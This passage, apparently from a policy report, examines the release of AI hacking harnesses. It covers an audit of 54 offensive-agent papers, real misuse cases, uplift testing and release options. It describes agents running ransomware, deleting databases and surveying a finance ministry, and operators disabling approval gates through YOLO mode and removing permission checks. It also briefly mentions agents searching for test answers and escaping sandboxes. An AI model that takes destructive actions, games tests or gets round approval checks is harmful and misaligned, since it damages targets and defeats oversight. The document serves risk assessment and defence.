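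Happe and Cito's audit, which scored papers on containment, also covers misuse by third parties. It includes 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each describing an offensive agent. They found 35 through Scopus, a database of academic publications, and the other 19, all preprints, by following citations forward from two early papers, one of which was their own.

Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven dimensions. Some came from the Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 ethical principles for computing research, and others from the 2026 ethics rules of security conferences. The dimensions include whether a paper identifies the people affected, recognises dual use, protects the lab, restricts the release and gives defenders advice. For most dimensions, the possible scores were explicit, partial, absent and not applicable. One author coded the papers first. Two AI models then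 coded them with the same codebook, and Happe and Cito reviewed the disagreements.

| What the papers report | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one measure to protect the lab | 91% |
| Recognition of dual use | 57% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15% |
| Code published | 39% |
| No code published, but full offensive prompts | 11% |
| Code and prompts withheld or restricted for stated security reasons | 7% |
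| Code and prompts withheld without such a reason | 43% |

Nearly all of the papers therefore describe protections for the experiment, and few report a concrete measure to protect a non-consenting target after publication. Recognising the problem doesn't seem to be enough, since only seven of the 31 papers that mention dual use report a concrete countermeasure.

The audit's introduction describes the 15% figure as the share of papers with countermeasures for defenders, but its tables count any concrete countermeasure. Of the eight papers counted, four withheld their work or restricted access to it for security reasons, and the other four (7% of the total) gave defenders advice specific to AI agents. If general advice is included, such as hardening systems and exposing fewer services, the share rises to a third.

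Researchers who published their code or prompts recognised dual use more often than those who didn't, in 70% of papers against 44%, and the two groups were equally likely to report a concrete countermeasure. Those who published are therefore not obviously more careless. Most of the papers that withheld their material gave no security reason, so the decision may not have been about misuse.

The audit also gives a reason to be cautious about relying on the companies that host models. Nine of the 54 papers describe getting around a model's safeguards, and none of the nine reports telling the company. If researchers routinely get around safeguards, determined criminals probably can too.

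Happe and Cito also give the most charitable count they can. They assume that everyone who withheld code did so to prevent abuse, accept general advice as a countermeasure, and treat anyone who protected their lab as having implicitly recognised dual use. The share of papers recognising dual use then rises to 96%, and the share with countermeasures to 70%. But 23 of the 38 papers with countermeasures on this count only withheld their code and prompts, without giving a security reason, and researchers keep code private for many other reasons, including commercial ones. Protecting a lab also doesn't show that a researcher has thought about misuse, since someone worried only about accidents would do the same.

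The audit measures only what researchers reported. A group may have privately warned a company or decided against releasing a more dangerous version without saying so in the paper. The scores also depend partly on one person's initial judgement, and Happe is an author of five of the papers. With only 54 papers, most comparisons between subgroups are too uncertain to rely on heavily. But 49 papers report protecting the lab, while eight report a concrete countermeasure against misuse, and it would take a great many scoring errors to close that gap.

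## Released AI hacking tools used against real targets

Attackers have used at least one publicly released harness, a general-purpose agent called Hermes, against real networks. There is much weaker public evidence that they have used tools released specifically for hacking, although those tools have caused considerable alarm.

### Grading the evidence

Evidence that criminals have repurposed a tool must show both that someone attacked a non-consenting target and that they used the tool to do it. News reports often support only one of these claims.

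The weakest evidence that a tool has been used against real targets is that it is public and people have downloaded it. Forum posts by apparent criminals who say they are using the tool are slightly better evidence, though the posters may be boasting or have something to sell. Logs, settings or stolen files that investigators recover from an attack are much stronger, and can show which tool ran and against whom. The best evidence is confirmation by the target, or by an authority that has examined the target's systems.

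Nearly all the first reports of these cases come from companies that sell protection against attacks, so they have an interest in raising alarm. Dismissing their reports would still be a mistake, because they are often the only outsiders who have seen the evidence. It is more useful to establish exactly what they saw, which usually means going back to the first report because later ones tend to drop its qualifications.

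### HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI is an open-source harness that connects AI models to more than 150 security tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*, its stated purposes include penetration testing, security research and automating bug bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

Check Point Research, a security company's research team, first raised the alarm in *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025). About a week earlier, Citrix had disclosed three serious flaws in NetScaler, its networking equipment. Check Point reported that within hours of HexStrike's release, people on the dark web were discussing how to use it on these flaws. Its evidence included screenshots of posts by "alleged threat actors", according to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security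 AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. Such posts don't establish that anyone used the tool in an attack.

In the same sentence as the forum posts, Check Point's summary also mentions that attackers installed programs that gave them control of servers. These break-ins don't show that anyone used HexStrike. Attackers were already exploiting the main flaw when Citrix disclosed it on 26 August (SC Media, 2025), and IT-Online connects the programs with exploitation of the flaw in general.

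The claims about HexStrike became stronger as others repeated them. In its key findings, Check Point says the attackers claimed that HexStrike cut the time needed for an attack from days to under ten minutes. SC Media presents a similar figure as Check Point's own view of the tool's capabilities. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, states that the tool's use resulted in real-world breaches. The forum posts Check Point cites are much weaker evidence than that entry suggests.

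### Villager

Villager combines DeepSeek's AI models with Kali Linux, a widely used collection of security tools. Cyberspike, a group based in China, presented it as a product for red teams, who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. A former capture-the-flag player uploaded it to PyPI in late July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). As with HexStrike, it is unclear what safeguards Villager came with.

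The security company Straiker published the first report on 11 September. In *Cyberspike Villager*, Regalado and Rousseau (2025) counted about 10,000 downloads of Villager in two months. They warned of a "realistic risk" that criminals would widely adopt it, as they had Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool.

PyPI's download counts include repeat installations and copies made by automated systems, so Villager's ten thousand downloads don't mean that it had ten thousand users, let alone that many attackers. Presumably nobody who installed the malicious package from Anthropic's test was planning an attack. According to Briefly's *AI-powered penetration tool downloaded 10K times*, Regalado said that people downloaded Villager "every day, not massively but consistently", and that it had legitimate uses.

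ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* went further, attributing all 10,000 downloads to "hackers" in its full headline and reporting that people were already using Villager for attacks. Particle.news' *AI Pentest Tool 'Villager' Nears 11,000 PyPI Downloads* traces Straiker's claim of active use to sightings on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. An upload shows that somebody had a copy and wanted it checked, and that person could well have been a defender. So the evidence shows little more than that Villager was available, though this doesn't rule out attacks that nobody has traced to it.

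### T3MP3ST

T3MP3ST quickly caused alarm, before anyone had reported harm from it. It turns general coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, into a team of hacking agents. A researcher known as elder-plinius released it as open source, and the earliest coverage in ThreatCluster's *T3MP3ST Framework Turns AI Coding Agents into Autonomous Red-Teaming Operators* (2026) dates from 6 July. The project is meant for security researchers, engineers and "power users", according to SourcePulse's *T3MP3ST by elder-plinius*. About a week after its creation, it had 4,308 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to find again.

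The release has an "authorized use only" condition, which restricts only people willing to obey it. According to a summary of the project on Elektrine, its design principles include "no gatekeeper", and some of its eight agent roles did not fully work yet.

On 11 July, OECD's *AI Tool T3MP3ST Automates Hacking with Claude Code* (2026) warned of unauthorised access and data breaches but stated that nobody had reported actual harm. The first coverage had appeared only five days earlier, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the tool is safe. The warning may prove correct, but as a prediction it adds no evidence that people repurpose such tools.

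Misuse also depends on which coding agent the user connects to T3MP3ST. With Claude Code and Codex, the company that hosts the model normally keeps some control, but T3MP3ST also works with Hermes, which can use models from many companies.

### JadePuffer

In late June 2026, an attacker used an AI agent for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Sysdig, a cloud security company, named the attacker JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the first report on the attack, came out on 1 July and calls it the first documented case of an AI agent running a whole extortion operation.

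According to Clark, the agent broke into one server and used it to reach its real target, a company's live database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, then deleted whole databases, and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the records. Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of the attacker's code, many with comments explaining the agent's reasons. After one failed login, the agent sent a working fix within 31 seconds. This is good evidence that an AI agent did the work.

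But Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions or configuration, so it is unclear whether the attacker downloaded a public harness, modified one, or wrote their own. That also makes it impossible to know what the developer intended, whether the harness had an approval gate, or how long after any release the attack came. JadePuffer shows what an attacker can do with an agent, but it can't be counted as a case of a repurposed release.

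The evidence of harm comes from traces of the attack. Sysdig collected the code on the first server, which may have been a decoy set up to study attackers. Clark refers to text "planted" there for the agent to read, but doesn't call the server a decoy. Sysdig did not name the owner of the database, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026). Clark points out that the only evidence that the attacker also stole data is a comment in the agent's code. Later in July, Sysdig reported that JadePuffer had returned to the first server with ransomware designed to destroy AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*.

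The agent also had more human help than "end-to-end" suggests. Clark told CyberScoop that a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also had a database password that it had not found during the operation. Scholes (2026) of Expel, another security company, reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* a colleague's view that the person directing the agent looked distinctly unskilled, partly because the key was lost. Scholes offers this as a reason for calm, but it may be more worrying, because if the operator really was unskilled, the agent probably supplied most of the ability to do the damage.

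### Hermes and the Thai finance ministry

The AI company Nous Research released Hermes in February 2026 as a general-purpose open-source agent, not as a hacking tool. By July it had more than 140,000 stars on GitHub. Nous Research's *Security* describes an approval gate that compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and can require the user's approval if the command matches. Users can turn off the approval prompts with a documented option called YOLO mode. They can also confine the agent's commands to a container, a kind of sandbox.

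In July 2026, the security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko found 585 files on a server in Hong Kong that attackers had left open to the internet. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) reports that the files included attack code, stolen passwords and five logs of Hermes working on the ministry's systems. The logs confirm that the attackers used a publicly released harness, and they show that the operator had switched on YOLO mode. The attackers' activity dates back to at least mid-to-late June, about four months after Hermes was released.

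The logs show Hermes looking for ways to gain more control over the ministry's machines and searching folders that contained personnel records. Hunt.io and Diachenko conclude that the attackers compromised several systems, but they found no evidence that any files left the network and don't know how the attackers first got in. They also note that the stolen session data from one administration page doesn't prove that anyone logged in. Their claim that Hermes "largely" drove the attack seems less well supported, because the five logs cover only surveying and searching, and the server also held many scripts the operator could have run by hand.

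The traces establish which tool the attackers used, but the extent of the damage is less certain because Thai authorities have not publicly confirmed it. The national cybersecurity agencies acknowledged receiving Hunt.io's warning on 15 July. The finance ministry had not acknowledged the incident and did not answer questions, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. Thai officials then announced stronger defences against attacks involving AI agents, without mentioning the case.

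Hunt.io also searched for other Hermes installations and found 575 results files on openly accessible servers. The company says these files give insight into "operator activity", but an exposed Hermes file isn't a sign of crime, since many ordinary Hermes users have probably misconfigured a server too.

A second attacker had tried Hermes even earlier. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the log of a session from 7 May 2026 in which Hermes, running a DeepSeek model, chose targets and tried to break into them. All these attempts failed because of how the targets had configured their systems. The same attacker used conventional manual methods to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 still considers autonomous attacks practical and thinks these narrowly failed. That judgement comes from a company that sells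 defences, but its plain account of the failures makes the rest of its report more believable.

### What the safeguards did

No sandbox or approval gate visibly protected a non-consenting target in any of these cases. For HexStrike, Villager and JadePuffer, too little is known about the safeguards to judge them. For Hermes, both the approval gate and what attackers did with it are on record. The operator in Thailand turned off the approval prompts with a supported option, without needing to edit the code. Unit 42 found that the attacker it studied had also removed the permission checks from the AI tools on his own computer.

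Unit 42 describes Hermes as having "no built-in safety layer", which seems to contradict Nous Research's documentation of a check for dangerous commands. That check mainly protects the person running Hermes. Hermes skips it when the agent works inside a container, on the grounds that commands there can't harm the user's own machine. A few commands stay blocked even in YOLO mode, including ones that would wipe the user's disk. An attacker running Hermes might benefit from both the skipped check and the blocked commands.

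Nous Research has become more explicit about these limits. An April 2026 version of its *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) calls the approval system "a core security boundary". A later version treats the operating system as the only boundary against a hostile model and says the approval gate provides no containment. In separate advice on work computers, Nous Research describes its rules for blocking commands as "a guardrail against an honest-but-wrong agent".

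A better sandbox would have helped the attacker Unit 42 found. He told Hermes to start a file server, and it shared his entire home folder with the internet, including his passwords for AI services and his list of targets, which led Unit 42 to him. The files on the Thai attack also came from a server that its operator had left open. Investigators therefore know most about careless attackers, so the small number of well-documented cases is a poor guide to how many attacks there have been.

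Unit 42 could confirm the success of only one restriction, which OpenAI applied on its own servers. OpenAI refused some requests and disabled an account it believed was linked to the attacker. His main setup, Hermes with DeepSeek, was unaffected.

These cases also provide little evidence about uplift. Hermes clearly did some of the work in Thailand, but an operator who could write scripts for the ministry's own systems might have managed without it. In Unit 42's case, the attacker got further by hand than with the agent. Measuring what a release adds would require comparing similar people attempting the same tasks with and without it, which investigators can't do from an attacker's files.

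## Testing what a stranger could do with the release

Before release, a developer can make the comparison that investigators can't make afterwards. The full assessment has seven steps:

1. List every part that strangers will receive.
2. Switch off every safeguard that a stranger could remove.
3. Measure what the remaining system can do.
4. Repeat the measurement with a stronger model.
5. Compare the results with what people can already get.
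6. Estimate what defenders gain.
7. Write down the decision and the harm it accepts.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is p₁ − p₀, where p₀ is the share of tasks a person completes with the tools already available, and p₁ is the share completed with those tools plus the release. Both shares are measured for the same kind of person, on the same tasks, with the same time and money for each task. Uplift depends heavily on the person, since a tool that helps a student a great deal may add nothing for a professional.

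Marginal risk is the increase in expected harm that the release causes. Harm depends on how many attacks people attempt (N), how often the attacks succeed (p) and how much damage a success does on average (h). A simple way to write marginal risk is therefore:

N₁ × p₁ × h₁ − N₀ × p₀ × h₀

The first term describes the world with the release, and the second describes the same world without it. A tool that makes attacks less tedious but no more likely to succeed has no uplift in the sense above, but it can still increase the risk by raising N. The marginal risk can also be negative if defenders use the release to fix enough weaknesses.

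In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate about open models with their paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Marginal risk is the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. Under the paper's framework, anyone who thinks open models are dangerous should name a threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, and give evidence of additional risk. They should also consider how easily society could defend against the new risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found the research of the time too thin to establish the marginal risk.

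Choosing a baseline has become harder since then, because existing technology now includes many AI hacking tools. Surveys have catalogued more than 81 prototypes of AI systems for penetration testing, according to *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026). Suppose the best public tools succeed at 5% of a set of tasks, and each of the next ten releases adds two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report a small uplift over the previous release, but the success rate will have risen to 25% by the tenth.

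Developers can also use one another's releases as the baseline. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The conditions included a public acknowledgement. But if every company had such a rule, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

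A baseline fixed at an earlier date avoids both problems, but it counts harm already made possible by other people's releases against the developer. Withholding one more tool wouldn't prevent that harm, so developers need the current baseline to decide whether withholding a release would help. The fixed baseline is better for noticing when many small steps together call for stronger precautions. Developers should probably report both, and treat their own earlier releases as part of their contribution rather than part of the background.

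Either baseline should include only what the stranger could use. Publishing a powerful model can still be harmful if an equivalent one exists but only vetted customers can reach it.

### Listing the parts and removing the safeguards

A harness release usually contains more than the harness. Happe and Cito published Cochise with tools for replaying its runs and a collection of logs. The logs record every prompt, model reply, command and command output, so a reader can see which attacks worked without paying to run a model. Prompts can matter as much as code. In an earlier version of Cochise, the scenario prompt specified which of two nearly identical hacking tools was more stable and how to write commands for it. Even minor advice like this can turn an agent that keeps failing into one that works.

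For each part on its list, the imagined university group asks who might want it, what they would change, and what they could do afterwards. Security engineers call this threat modelling. Happe and colleagues recommend using a method designed for AI agents, such as MAESTRO, and want publishers and conferences to require the resulting threat model. For its approval gate, the group might write that a criminal would delete the gate in a few minutes and then leave the agent running overnight.

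The group then sorts its safeguards by who will control them after the release. The stranger will control the approval gate, the list of permitted addresses and any warnings in the prompt, so the group switches all of these off for the test. A hosted model's provider will still control its refusals, so the group can test one hosted model with refusals in place, but it should also test an open-weight model with its refusals removed. A developer who plans to publish weights must also test versions retrained for hacking. Large developers also reduce refusals for testing. OpenAI said the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". That incident is also a reason to strengthen the sandbox before removing the other safeguards.

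### Measuring what remains

The comparison is fair only if the release and the public alternatives are tested with the same model, tasks, time and budget. One of the alternatives should be an ordinary coding agent, since a stranger who can't get the group's harness could ask a coding agent to do the hacking instead.

In a small comparison of this kind, Happe and Cito ran mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness for programming work, against the same practice network as Cochise. It managed the first break-ins but did not go on to multi-stage attacks. They call this a pilot result for one pairing of harness and model, and they expect harnesses to matter less as models improve. Even so, the result is in some tension with their argument that the danger of Cochise comes from the model, not the harness.

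They also cite research in which more structured harnesses improved smaller models' performance in attacks on several machines. If that holds generally, a harness adds most to the small open-weight models that a stranger can run without a provider monitoring them. A group that tests its harness only with the best commercial model could therefore wrongly conclude that the harness adds almost nothing.

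### Newer models in Cochise

Researchers seldom consider how better models will affect their tools. Of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit, nine mention that future models would affect how well the prototype works, and only two of those add that the prototype would also become easier to abuse.

Happe and colleagues report that Cochise performed 16 to 25 times better with models that appeared from late 2025, but they don't specify the measure. The published results allow a rough check. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025), an early version of Cochise used OpenAI's o1 to plan and GPT-4o to carry out the plan. The 2026 paper reports results for two newer models. In both papers, the agent started inside the same kind of practice network and tried to take over user accounts.

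| | o1 and GPT-4o (2025) | Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Accounts taken over per hour | 0.9 | 15.77 | 37.75 |
| Average cost per account | $17.47 | $0.11 | $0.74 |

The 2025 rate comes from an average of 1.8 accounts per two-hour run. On this measure, the gain is about 18-fold with Gemini, within the reported range, and 42-fold with Claude, far above it, so Happe and colleagues may have used a different measure.

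Happe and Cito also changed the harness, so not all of this gain comes from the models. For example, the 2025 version normally gave its planner the full history of commands and outputs, whereas the 2026 version gives it a summary and keeps findings in a separate store. Counting accounts can also exaggerate the gain in skill. An agent that takes over a domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's accounts, can copy all the credentials stored there at once, so one additional success may produce dozens of accounts. The results also varied a lot between runs.

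The change is substantial even with these caveats. In 2025, the agent took over one to three accounts per run. In 2026, both newer models took complete control of at least one of the network's three domains in every run, and of all three domains in three runs out of five.

OpenAI made a cleaner comparison by running two of its models in the same research harness on known flaws in Linux. GPT-5.6 Sol developed working exploits for 166 of them and GPT-6 Cyber for 948, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The harness can't explain that difference, but GPT-6 Cyber's special training for security work may explain part of it.

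### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The university group tests its harness on 50 hacking tasks. With today's best model, the harness solves 4 and the best public tools solve 3. The group also has early access to the next model, with which the harness solves 20.

If the group looks only at today's results, it will probably publish. Its harness solves 4 of the 50 tasks and the public tools solve 3, a difference that could easily be chance. But the code will stay online for years, and the next model may be out in months. The group might then compare 20 with 3 and decide to withhold everything.

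That second comparison is unfair because it tests the new model in the group's harness but the old one in the public tools. Other people will upgrade their tools to the new model too, so the group also needs to measure how the public tools score with it. The group's decision depends mostly on that score.

| Comparison | Group's harness | Public tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model in both | 4 | 3 | 1 |
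| Next model in the harness only | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Next model in both, if public tools improve a lot | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Next model in both, if public tools improve a little | 20 | 6 | 14 |

If the public tools reach 19, the new model accounts for nearly all of the danger, and withholding the harness would protect hardly anyone. The model's developer then makes the decision that matters. If the public tools reach only 6, the harness makes much better use of the new model than anything else available, and the group should be very reluctant to publish code that it can't take back.

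The totals also don't show which tasks each tool solves. Uplift compares the public tools alone with the public tools plus the release. If the 4 tasks the harness solves today are all different from the 3 the public tools solve, a stranger with both can solve 7, so the uplift is 4 tasks rather than the 1 found by subtracting the totals.

Finally, the best public tool may be the group's own harness from last year. In that case, a difference of one task shows only that this year's version performs about as well as last year's, so the group should also compare its work with what was available before it published anything.

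Most groups won't get early access to the next model, but they can run their harness with the last three or four generations of models and see how steeply the score rises. This forecast is crude, but it's better than assuming no improvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models went from 27% on capture-the-flag tests in August 2025 to 76% in November.

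### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. It is based on what a model can do rather than how much it adds to what is already available, so it doesn't move when a competitor releases something similar. This makes it a useful check on a series of releases that each add little but together add a lot.

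High is OpenAI's second-highest level of cybersecurity risk, below Critical, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A model at the High level could produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws or help with stealthy intrusions into companies, according to a summary by Particle News. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

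The rating was a judgement rather than the result of a single test. Before the release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, citing internal tests and expert assessments. This is a sensible burden of proof, because a developer who waits for firm evidence that a model is dangerous may get it too late.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, introduced a version of Astra tuned for security work. OpenAI also rated this model Critical, having rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High. Bot Mutiny, citing the announcement, reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1% on ExploitGym, the test whose answers OpenAI's agents had searched for in July.

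Penligent, a company that sells AI security tools, says ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn known flaws into working exploits in a controlled environment. A high score is therefore evidence for only half of what the Critical level describes, because it doesn't show that a model can find new flaws. OpenAI's results on Firefox are better evidence of that ability. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classed as high severity. It also showed that 30 known problems were worse than people had thought. GPT-6 Cyber is built on a model that had already reached Critical, so its rating would have been unsurprising even with a lower ExploitGym score.

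Scores from different announcements may not be comparable. An earlier version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. GPT-5.6 Cyber was later reported to score only 32.1%, even though Penligent notes that OpenAI found it to be the better model. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the test in between, such as the tasks or the time allowed.

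OpenAI released both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber even though they had reached the Critical threshold. It strengthened Astra's protections and released it broadly, and it opened GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers first. A developer can use a threshold like this to decide when to add safeguards, but somebody still has to decide whether those safeguards are good enough for the form of release. Most of them would stop working once someone downloaded a published harness or open weights.

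### How the results can mislead

A test can easily understate what a model can do because the testers get less out of it than a determined user would, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. In the 2025 Cochise experiments, about 36% of the agent's commands were invalid. One password-cracking program failed 94% of the time because the agent gave it badly formatted input. Each run ended after two hours, leaving an average of 6.5 promising leads unexplored. A stranger could fix the formatting and let the agent run longer.

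OpenAI measures capabilities at a model's maximum reasoning effort to find the upper bound. A university group may not be able to afford that on every task, but it can double the time and budget on a few of them. If the score rises, the original result underestimated what the model can do.

Tests on laboratory networks can overstate the danger to well-defended targets, and they can also hide improvement between models. Happe and Cito compare their practice network to that of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company. The agent starts inside the network, and in the 2025 version it also received a list of likely usernames. A well-defended bank would be much harder to attack. A network this easy also leaves little room to measure progress, because an agent that already takes over all three domains in most runs can't do much better, even with a more capable model.

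The practice network is also public, and people have posted guides to breaking into it, so a model might have learned the passwords in training and could then skip the hard steps. The 2025 study searched its logs for such shortcuts and found none, but testers would have to repeat that search with every new model.

An agent that succeeds at separate tasks may still fail to complete a whole attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main benchmarks leave out important steps, such as combining several exploits and keeping control of compromised machines.

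Most tests also ignore cost and scale, and I suspect—

though it is hard to prove—that this is their most serious omission. An agent that fails 92% of the time sounds harmless. Zhuo and colleagues argue that criminals who attack thousands of targets can profit from very low success rates, provided each attempt is cheap. In the invented example, suppose an attempt costs $2. With today's model, the harness then costs $25 per success, and with the next model $5. A criminal who earns $500 from an average victim would be happy with either.

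These sums assume that results on the 50 tasks carry over to real targets, and they leave out other expenses, such as gaining initial access to a network. But the running costs are low. Cochise with Gemini 3 Flash cost an average of $1.75 an hour, while penetration-testing companies typically charge between $100 and $300. A useful report therefore gives the cost per success and the amount of human help alongside the success rate.

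### What defenders gain and what the developer accepts

Capable models can help defenders a great deal. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security problems in Firefox in April 2026, after it began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. This favours defenders, but OpenAI warned that the advantage may shrink.

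A developer should count only the benefits that this release would add. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and the maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking tool, were already spending hours a day on good AI-assisted reports. The benefits of a research harness may also be fairly indirect. Happe and Cito released Cochise to make experiments easier to reproduce and compare, not as a tool for working security testers. Some of that benefit comes from the logs alone, which let researchers study an agent's behaviour without running one.

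The last step is to write the decision down. Only four of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision to go ahead. The security conference USENIX now expects authors to do this, and to list any risks they haven't mitigated. Happe and Cito suggest also stating how future models could change the analysis.

The university group should record the models, budgets and baselines it used, so that others can repeat the comparison. It should also describe the harm it is accepting in concrete terms, because "our tool has dual-use potential" commits it to nothing. It would be more honest to write that some people will probably run the harness against small companies with poorly maintained networks, that the group won't be able to stop them, and that it is publishing anyway because the public tools are nearly as good. The group should also record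 a result that would change its mind, such as a new model that doubles the harness's lead over the public tools. By then it can't recall the copies, but it can still stop publishing improvements.

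## Releasing a tool: findings only, partial code, vetted copies or a hosted service

Once a developer knows roughly how much a harness would help attackers, they next decide what form to release it in. The options form a scale from publishing nothing to publishing everything. This idea comes from Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which ranks ways of releasing an AI system from fully closed to fully open. For a hacking harness, the scale has about six steps.

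### Six forms of release

| Form of release | What a third party can still do | Can the developer reverse it? | Cost in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold everything | Build a similar tool, or steal this one | Yes, by publishing later | Total, since nobody can check the work |
| Publish findings and patches only | Learn which attacks work, and study a patch to find the flaw it fixes | No, but the tool stays private | High, since readers must trust the results |
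| Publish a paper without prompts and exploit details | Rebuild the harness from the description | No, but the rest stays private | Fairly high, since others can test the idea but not repeat the experiment |
| Give code to vetted applicants | Get a copy from an applicant who leaks or loses it | Only by refusing future applicants | Low for those approved, high for everyone else |
| Run a hosted service | Attack whatever the service's checks let through | Yes, by cutting off users or closing it | Moderate, since others can run the tool but not inspect it |
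| Publish everything | Run, change and redirect the tool | No | None |

These options are ordered by how many people can use the tool, which isn't the same as how much control the developer keeps. A hosted service might have a thousand users and a vetting scheme only twenty, but the developer can cut off any user of the service and can't take back a copy it has handed out. A developer who is mainly worried about making a mistake it can't undo should prefer the hosted service, if it can afford to run one.

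The university group probably can't run a hosted service. It would have to pay for servers, keep someone on call and check that users own their targets, as AWS does. A host can also turn away people who have a good reason to use the service. Happe and colleagues report that when Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in, cybersecurity safeguards on its preferred hosted model blocked its requests, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model.

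Publishing only findings and patches works best for an agent that discovers new flaws, which few research prototypes do. Only one of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit reported a new vulnerability, and the rest mostly automated known attacks. A typical group choosing this option would therefore publish success rates and some advice for defenders, but no patches.

Removing details from a paper offers less protection than it once did, because a coding model can probably rebuild a harness of a few hundred lines from a good description. Withholding the prompts may matter more than withholding the code, though some papers in the audit printed their prompts and kept the code private. Happe and colleagues recommend that research serving both attack and defence control access to its attacking components. The university group could do this by publishing its practice network, scoring code and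 defensive advice, and giving the agent only to people it has vetted.

### Releasing only a defensive agent

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need AI agents that can hack, because attackers will build them anyway. They propose releasing to the public only defensive products made from the agents' work, not the agents themselves.

Developers would first save each version of an offensive agent, measure its abilities on standard tests and assign it a release tier. The tier would determine where the agent may run and what it may do there. The agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, which closely copy real systems but have no route to the public internet. Tamper-evident logs would record every tool call. Developers would then turn the recorded attacks into suggested patches and regression tests, which check that a flaw hasn't come back. They would also use the offensive agents to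 train or supervise defensive ones that detect flaws, explain their causes and repair them. Zhuo and colleagues say these defensive agents "can be safely released".

Under the proposal, third parties never get the offensive agent. This depends on the range staying closed, which the escapes at Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026 show is hard even for rich companies. The proposal also assumes that nobody can repurpose the defensive agent for attacks.

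That assumption looks doubtful. Suppose a defensive agent examines a file-sharing program and finds that a very long file name makes it overwrite its own memory. The agent explains the cause, writes a patch, and adds a regression test containing a file name that crashes the old version. The program's maintainer needs all of this. But an attacker who runs the same agent on somebody else's software also learns where the flaw is, why it exists and what triggers it. Turning a crash into control of a machine can still take a lot of skill, but the agent has already done a valuable part of the attack.

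Zhuo and colleagues want defensive agents to work without "the dangerous action space of an attacker", meaning the set of actions an attacking agent can take. Much of that set comes from the harness, which a third party can replace. If the limits come from training instead, Zhuo and colleagues' own criticisms of other safeguards apply. They argue that attackers can cheaply undo safety training by training a model further, and that restricted models can leak. They don't explain why a defensive agent would be an exception.

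Their table of test results from early 2026 gives no sign that agents are good at repair but bad at attack, either. The best agent in one security test fixed 22.3% of the flaws, and the best agent in another produced inputs that triggered 28.9% of the flaws in that test. The two tests differ too much for a close comparison.

A weaker version of the assumption is more plausible, and it requires only that a defensive agent be of little extra use to attackers compared with what they already have. A developer can test this by putting the agent in an offensive harness, retraining it a little and measuring what it can do. If the result is worrying, the developer can host the agent and check that users own the code they submit, or give maintainers the patches and keep the agent private. Even a patch helps attackers for a while, since they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and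 attack anyone who hasn't updated.

### Vetted copies: the case of Cobalt Strike

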